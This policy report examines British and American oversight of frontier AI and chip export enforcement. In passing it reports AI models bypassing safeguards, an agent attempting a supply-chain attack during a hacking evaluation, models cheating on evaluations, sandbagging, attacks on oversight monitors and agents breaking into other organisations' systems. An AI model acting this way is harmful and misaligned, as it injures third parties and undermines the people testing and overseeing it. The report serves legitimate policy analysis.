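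Anthropic's models are the hardest case for the voluntary system. A peer told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that the institute had found ways around the guardrails of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before launch, that some of these could have yielded instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the models anyway. The minister did not dispute this account and confirmed that the institute had tested both models. Anthropic may have repaired the worst faults or thought the remaining risk acceptable, but either way the company made the decision and the institute could only advise. A licensing body could have required Anthropic to repair the faults and submit the models for a second test.

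### What an evaluator needs compute for

The main use of compute is to give AI agents enough time to succeed. An agent works by producing tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and most tests cut it off after a set number. In *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute raised the limit and found that about 8% of its hacking tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some took 50 million. No model could finish the 20-hour network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

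The researchers also estimated the longest hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. This was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If a licence condition barred the release of any model that could reliably do a full day's hacking, the same model would pass when tested with 2.5 million tokens and fail with 50 million. The regulator therefore has to write the test budget into the condition, and raise it as tokens get cheaper for attackers. More compute doesn't help on every task, though, and on a set of health questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

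Agents' results vary between attempts, so testers have to repeat each task. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of tests by the institute and the security company Irregular, gives the cost of an attempt with 50 million tokens as about $10 on average and $60 at most. If the institute ran ten attempts at each of 78 hacking tasks, the number in its analysis of token budgets, it would pay $7,800 at the average price and $46,800 at the maximum. Work that would take a person a week can use billions of tokens. At the average price of $200 per billion, ten attempts at each of 78 such tasks would cost at least $156,000.

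The newest models can cost much more to run. Bowley's rough estimate for Mythos was $2,900 to $3,500 for each successful network attack, or around $1,000 an attempt. The institute could still pay for a great many attempts out of £66 million, but it is shorter of time than money. The AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* describes evaluations that grow longer and more expensive while rapid releases leave less time to run them. The institute's researchers built a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough and directs the remaining compute to uncertain results.

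The institute also needs its own or rented chips to work on models whose weights are public, for example by retraining a model to see whether a safeguard survives. In October 2026 the institute reported on open protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it. A regulator that accepted filtered data as proof of safety, without retraining the model to check, would be approving a safeguard that a determined user could remove.

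Regulators also need compute to test the tools they might require companies to use. The institute has compared ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", when a model deliberately performs badly on a test. In July 2026 it published lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their own models. A licence condition requiring such a monitor may achieve little if nobody outside the company has tried to evade the monitor.

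For heavier work, the institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of national computing capacity, in the AI Research Resource (the UK's public AI supercomputers) and a programme to build a still larger machine. That figure is the value of facilities that other researchers also use, not of the institute's share. Priority access is most useful when several urgent tests arrive together.

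The institute has to house all this compute securely. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents at the institute took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that others rely on. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated the model's behaviour and changed the security of its test environment. In October it said that work remained. The EU's AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about a similar kind of failure. A licensing body that tests dangerous abilities would have to meet its own containment conditions, and someone else would need to check that it did.

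### Would regulatory powers spoil it?

Some of the institute's supporters think it gets good access because it is not a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argued that Parliament should make it an independent statutory body but not a regulator, because regulating would undermine its position as a trusted technical adviser. It compared the institute with the National Physical Laboratory, which develops measurement standards. The argument is plausible, because developers share unreleased models and discuss their weaknesses with the institute's staff, and a company that expected a fine would bring its lawyers to those conversations.

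But the lack of powers alone can't explain the institute's success. The American testing centre has no powers either, yet Transformer found none of its discoveries in the system cards that list several British ones. The American centre has about a sixth of the institute's funding and less than a third of its staff. Legal powers also haven't ended co-operation elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office when it could already fine them, although the Office found those documents insufficient.

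The institute's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained, according to The New York Times, although the institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Access is voluntary, so both may be true if the companies choose what to share. In a written answer in January 2026, the government declined to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release. A developer that refuses access, or grants it two days before launch, may therefore face no public consequences.

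Another government can also block access to models. In June 2026 the White House gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off foreign users of Mythos and Fable, according to a peer in the Lords debate. The following month the Commons science committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't oblige the US government to let the model leave the United States.

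The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when a model causes harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper also accepted that the UK might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, and objected only to giving the testing institute that job. It took as its example British data protection in health care, where the National Data Guardian issues guidance and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law.

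Separating the two bodies leaves open what the testers may tell the regulator. If they pass on everything, developers will treat them as inspectors, whatever the law calls them. But without any of their findings, the regulator would have to hire its own testers from the same small pool, and developers would have to fit two sets of tests into the weeks before a launch. Parliament could give the regulator the results of compulsory tests while keeping the institute's research discussions confidential. That would protect some of the trust, but developers would still worry that a weakness they first mentioned in those discussions could later turn up in a test.

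The quality of the evidence is a harder obstacle. In 2024 the institute thought the science too immature to certify a model as safe, and techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade body, described the institute's tests as early warnings, not stamps of approval. The methods have improved since, but in July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so a score alone can mislead. An adviser can publish a doubtful result with caveats, but a licensing body must grant or refuse the licence and then defend its decision against a company with excellent lawyers and the original training data.

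### British law in December 2026

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After it won, its first legislative programme repeated the aim, but the government has not passed such a law. In May 2026, according to Hansard, a minister defended the existing approach, under which each sector's regulator deals with AI where people use it, and pointed to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. In August 2026, Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the manifesto had relied on hypothetical future abilities and that models such as Mythos now had them.

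The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents increased the pressure. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the Business and Trade Committee later that month that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The Business and Trade Committee (2026) also complained that its request for a meeting with the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

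On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI and that independent experts should be able to check developers' work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) offers companies the institute's help with evaluations and asks them to be transparent, but it announces no AI bill and no power to compel testing. The government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under security rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That could cover part of a licence's security condition, but developers would still not need permission to train or release a model in Britain.

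## The US government's 2026 decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The British institute's American counterpart, a testing centre, also has no legal powers and has far less money. Although Congress had passed no licensing law, in June 2026 the US government used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of use and informal pressure to get OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 customers. Officials in the White House and the Commerce Department made the decisions while the testing centre ran its tests.

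### The testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It was founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and later renamed by the Trump administration. Its $15 million for 2026 consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government fund for modernising technology. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. That implies CAISI has at most about 80 people, or about 30 if the comparison covers only technical staff. It would then have between $190,000 and $500,000 a year per person for salaries, offices and compute.

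The staff are highly regarded. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's work on making language models do what people intend. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by June 2026. It also says CAISI had published them all, which is doubtful. NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public reporting of the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

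In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House acted when it realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's account, which is that it chose someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring process. If the Post is right, the government turned away a qualified candidate for having worked at a company CAISI tests, and a licensing body with that policy would have few candidates left.

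By May, CAISI also had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department deleted the description of the agreements from its website that month without explanation. Developers could leave any of these agreements, and neither they nor the rest of the government had to act on CAISI's findings.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, PBS reported. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, gives it up to 30 days.

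Press accounts differ on what the order requires, but the text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), settles most of the disagreements. It makes three bodies responsible for developing a classified test of how well AI models can hack:

- the Treasury;
- the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks;
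- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks.

They must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, which takes part through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

A "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold. The order didn't set the threshold, but gave the agencies 60 days to work it out and left the final determination to the director of the NSA. Developers can't calculate a model's score on a classified test in advance, as they can its training compute, but they can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The definition covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

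The review is voluntary. The order tells agencies to design a framework through which developers "would be able to" give the government access, and it contains no penalty for declining. The 30 days are a maximum, and they come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", a group of early users that the developer and the government choose together. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) instead puts the 30 days before broader release, and Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* puts them before public release. Under the order's wording, the government sees the model first, then the selected partners, then the public, and there is no set length for the partners' stage. Thirty days would be enough for the British institute's light and standard tests, but might not be for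 a model that needed its full set.

The order's wording does not bar mandatory licensing, although a White House official later cited it as doing so. Nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a licensing, preclearance or permit requirement, which means only that agencies cannot use that section as their legal basis for one. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence from Anthropic.

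The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies must pay for the work from existing funds, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the software-flaw clearinghouse the order requires it to set up. CISA was poorly placed to take on more work, having lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025. In early 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had just replaced its acting director and that the nominee for the permanent post was still awaiting Senate confirmation. The order also requires the government's personnel office to expand a hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists, but new recruits could hardly have helped to design a test due in 60 days.

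Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Among other things, it directs the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies to work with companies on protecting data centres and advanced AI. This comes closest to the security condition in licensing proposals, but it too relies on companies to cooperate.

### The halt to published evaluations

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. According to The Standing, the halt was to last until the agencies had put the new order into effect. The halt came within a week of the order, and no finding about the quality of CAISI's work seems to have prompted it.

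In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent on 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to let CAISI publish again where possible. He noted that CAISI's reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential and wanted the two agencies to work together.

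The government has good reason to keep some of this work secret, since a developer who knows the test questions can prepare a model for them. But it can publish the pass mark, the method and the overall result without revealing the questions. Without this information, outside researchers cannot find mistakes in a test, and a company cannot tell whether the government treated its model the same way as a competitor's.

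### Mythos and Fable, 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required an export licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign staff, could use either model. The company could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic described Fable as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and complained that the government had supplied only verbal evidence.

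That evidence came from Amazon. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If that is correct, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing beyond what they could already get from other models. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but the experiment is simple enough for a government laboratory to repeat in a few days.

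CAISI was well placed to do so. According to Transformer, it seems to have tested the model only days before the shutdown, and somebody reportedly briefed Fall on the model's capabilities. Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the decision. Lutnick signed the letter, but the decision came out of a contest among people close to the president, including Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and several business leaders. Amazon's report influenced the decision because it alarmed them. There is no sign that anyone had compared Fable with older models before the letter went out.

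Technical work had more influence on how the controls ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and said it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, its findings were an argument against imposing the shutdown as well as for ending it.

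On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) put the group at about 100 organisations. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could vet its users individually. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quoted Lutnick as writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, but The Next Web (2026) reported that nobody outside the talks knew what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

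Fable's return took longer. As of 29 June, the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed to it, according to Capacity. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers regained access on 1 July. Bessent and Wiles had been pressing the Commerce Department to reach an agreement with Anthropic, so it is hard to say how much the new classifier contributed to the decision.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious bypasses, technical staff to work beside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. This is valuable help for CAISI, which has $15 million a year, but it also means the centre will depend on Anthropic's staff and computers when it tests Anthropic's products. A licensing body in that position would need enough staff and compute of its own to check at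 least part of the results.

### GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launching it in three versions, called Sol, Terra and Luna. The company expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer individually and limit the launch to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

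TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the request followed concerns from Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices. OpenAI's own assessment found that Sol was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. OpenAI also judged the models to be below the "critical" level in its safety framework. The government has not published a competing assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether it disagreed with OpenAI's findings or thought the remaining risk too high.

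CAISI played a larger part this time. It carried out more tests after the limited launch, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July, 11 days after the launch, a source told Axios that OpenAI could go ahead with a general release, and the models went on public sale on 9 July. Transformer nevertheless calls CAISI's role in the GPT-5.6 decisions peripheral. Both accounts can be true if CAISI ran the tests and other officials decided how to act on the results.

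CAISI's management makes its role harder to judge. In about April, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. The officials whose concerns led to the limits on GPT-5.6 may therefore also have overseen the testers. That would have given them quick access to the results, but it would also have made it harder for CAISI to reach a conclusion they did not want.

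### Why the government could act so quickly

| Decision | Who took it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Remove CAISI's head | White House | 4 days into the job |
| Stop CAISI's publications | White House officials | Within 7 days of the executive order |
| Control access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Commerce Department, after a contest among the president's advisers | 3 days after release |
| Let selected users have Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | 14 days after the controls |
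| Lift all the controls | Commerce Department, after consulting other agencies | 18 days after the controls |
| Limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | About a month after the first previews |
| Release GPT-5.6 to everyone | OpenAI, after government testing and meetings | 11 days after the limited launch |

The Commerce Department could stop Fable in three days because it already had a suitable legal instrument, the "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send one without first publishing a rule or waiting for a test result. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and does not make them public.

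The department had never used the letters in this way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item.

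Both legal grounds were doubtful. The department had previously treated model weights, but not the model itself, as something it could control. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give it power over such remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power now. The rule about military intelligence applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter. Since the controls lasted less than three weeks, the court may never decide whether they were lawful.

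Attention from senior officials also sped things up. Seven officials, including two cabinet secretaries, joined the White House's first discussions of its response, according to a Politico report cited by Transformer. Anthropic and the government then held intense daily talks. Senior officials can settle in a phone call what a regulator might take months to decide, but they cannot do so for every model. If five companies had launched powerful models that month, the cabinet's time would have been a tighter limit than CAISI's supply of testers. A licensing body needs a routine in which technical staff settle the ordinary cases and pass only the hardest to senior officials.

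Stopping Fable was much quicker than restarting it. The government needed no technical staff to order Anthropic to switch the model off. Officials wanted evidence that the fault was gone before they allowed the model back on, so Anthropic had to build a new safeguard and CAISI had to test it. More testers might have shortened those 18 days, and comparing Fable with older models early on might have made the shutdown unnecessary.

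### Approval without known criteria

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, objected that a voluntary scheme had become an approval regime with no known criteria. A post by Lutnick on X supports that description. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. About a week later, a White House official denied that the government had given permission for GPT-5.6's release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

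The official was probably right that OpenAI could legally have refused the request. But the Commerce Department had shut down OpenAI's main competitor two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could reasonably expect similar treatment. A company that agrees to a request also has no order to challenge in court, whereas Anthropic's customer can sue over the export letter. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, also expect softer penalties for companies that stay out of the voluntary reviews. These companies may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

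Because there were no criteria, Anthropic could not know before launch what would lead to a shutdown, and OpenAI's customers could not know how to qualify for access. OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but warned that they kept the best tools from network defenders and others. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Defense Department had named a supply-chain risk in February. The limits on GPT-5.6 weaken that theory, though OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own launch.

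The government argues that the danger was too urgent for it to wait for a finished procedure. The agencies' framework was not due until August, but the models arrived in June. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would misuse the models. Mayer Brown thinks this concern has a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities. The limits on GPT-5.6 were meant to give American intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile governments could use the model. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

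This is a good argument for a short pause. If Amazon's technique had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, even a few days of public access could have led to serious damage, and officials may not have known on 12 June that the technique fell short of that. But it is a weaker argument for keeping Fable off the market until 1 July, because a comparison with older models would have shown fairly quickly how little the technique added. The government has published no evidence that contradicts Anthropic's comparison.

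Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging such cases, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure and low on the second. A regulator could adopt a scale like this, but should be wary of one written by the companies it would apply to, shortly after one of them had been shut down. The regulator would also need its own testers to do the scoring.

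### Changes since July

Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, becoming the third person in charge since April. Later that month NIST announced a new programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as using exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

The White House finalised its voluntary framework on 3 August, two days after the deadline and shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The framework tests how well models can hack. An official would not say what measures the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The start date was also secret (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary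 AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September the document was still unpublished (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Companies may know more than the public, since the White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to a meeting about the tests on 4 August.

In the autumn Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the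 Commerce Department. The move should get test results to decision-makers sooner, but it would take three senior people out of a small centre and put them under the political officials whose decisions their evidence ought to inform.

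## Chip export controls: enforcing conditions on hardware

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) holds the export powers that the department used against Anthropic's models. BIS normally applies these powers to physical goods, and it has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It grants licences, attaches conditions to them, inspects foreign buyers and fines companies that break the rules, which makes it the closest existing example of a licensing body for AI hardware.

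### How a chip licence works

A company that wants to export a controlled chip tells BIS what it is sending, to whom and for what use. BIS checks the names against its watch lists and passes the application to the departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action, and disagreements go to a committee. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, describes this process and some of its faults.

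Licence conditions typically limit who may receive an item and what they may do with it. The conditions for Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its current Blackwell range, are unusually detailed. Under a BIS rule of January 2026, an independent laboratory in the United States must test H200s before they go to China, and Nvidia can send China no more than half as many as it sells to American customers. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the reviewing agencies must also refuse a licence if they think the Chinese order would take chips from American buyers. To judge that, the agencies need sales data and economists more than chip engineers.

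Nobody knows yet how well these conditions work. China had received no H200s by April 2026, according to Senate testimony by Feith (2026), a former White House official. Nvidia has since stopped selling them there.

Defense Department officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the committee approved them. The officials found out by chance while looking up precedents for new applications. BIS replied that it had removed conditions from only five licences, because the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. The Defense Department disputed BIS's right to do so on its own. An AI licensing body that consults other agencies would need one shared record of its conditions, which would cost much less than hiring more inspectors.

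BIS carries out end-use checks to find out whether buyers obey the conditions. Before granting a licence, an official may visit the buyer to check that it is a real business with a plausible need for the chips. After shipment, an official may visit the data centre to confirm that the chips are there and that the right people are using them. If a foreign government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on a public list of companies it could not verify. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most controlled American goods. A suspect data centre could therefore go unvisited for four months before the buyer faces that penalty.

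### A few hundred people for millions of chips

BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in 2023, 53% more than in 2013, but its licensing arm had 218 positions in 2024, only one more than in 2013. BIS made 1,509 end-use checks in 2023, about one for every 25 applications, and these covered every kind of controlled item, not just chips. GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed, and BIS did not supply the model behind its staffing requests when GAO asked for it.

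Enforcement has grown faster, and in July the head of BIS asked Congress to more than double the enforcement budget (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The figure for fiscal 2025 comes from Peters (2026), who runs the enforcement arm, and the earlier count of officers abroad comes from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

| BIS enforcement | Earlier figure | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
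|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $87 million (fiscal 2025) | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 247 (fiscal 2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Officials abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

The 12 were all export control officers, but the 25 may include other enforcement staff, so the increase could be smaller than it looks. When the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* argued for more money, one officer covered Australia and all of South-East Asia, the main suspected route for chip smuggling.

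The whole bureau has $235 million for fiscal 2026 and wants $450 million, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Congress gave it less for 2026 than the $303 million requested in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit "should be orders of magnitude larger". Taken literally, that means at least 30,000 people, far more than the 669 positions would provide.

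Few of the new recruits would be technical staff. The request includes $11.7 million for 38 engineers and other specialists, or about $308,000 each, and would also fund 290 more enforcement agents. The specialists would assess technologies and help decide licence applications. They would also appear as expert witnesses in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. This balance is reasonable while BIS mostly traces shipments, but it would need a larger share of technical staff if it began to approve security features inside chips.

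By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million Blackwells, according to figures cited by the research organisation Epoch AI. That is more than 23,000 chips for each of the 299 enforcement positions. Many of those chips never left the United States, and one visit to a large data centre can cover tens of thousands. But Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The request would increase the enforcement budget by almost exactly the same factor, but only once.

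### What the big cases show about inspection

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia's own staff catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The press investigation that reported these numbers did not establish where the other 50,000 were, and some may be legitimately stored in a warehouse. Counting chips can reveal a shortfall like this one, but investigators still have to find the missing chips.

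Senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Megaspeed, among other subjects, on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It is disputed whether, and when, the Commerce Department warned Nvidia about Megaspeed. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the department's letters to the company.

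In the largest case, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, at least ten months before the charges. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company some time earlier. Stopping deliveries requires much less evidence than prosecuting, and a licensing body would want to be able to do both.

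Two of the gaps in enforcement look like failures of policy rather than staffing, which more inspectors would not have fixed. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on chip exports without formally replacing it. Feith argues that this let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips legally until BIS issued a clarification on 31 May 2026. He also points out that BIS was on course to add fewer names to the Entity List in 2026 than in any year for a decade, although reports of smuggling were multiplying.

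### How much gets through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough estimate of smuggling. It counts smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power, and estimates the total in two ways.

One calculation starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press reports covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. It discounted them for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which it based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

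The other calculation starts with dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI built on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces, found 132 listings for controlled chips and combined the stock sellers advertised with press reports. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS figure to 2025.

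| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they share data and methods, so their agreement is weak evidence. Epoch AI's range is also probably too narrow. Epoch AI averaged random draws from its two calculations, which narrowed the range by treating their errors as independent, but some of the same smuggled chips appear in both.

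Customs records are a better check because they don't depend on dealers or journalists. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the Super Micro allegations, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is unusual.

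If the central estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They would also exceed China's legal purchases from foreign makers, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents. The controls still made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, where smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. But a licensing body that missed a similar share of AI training would miss several frontier models.

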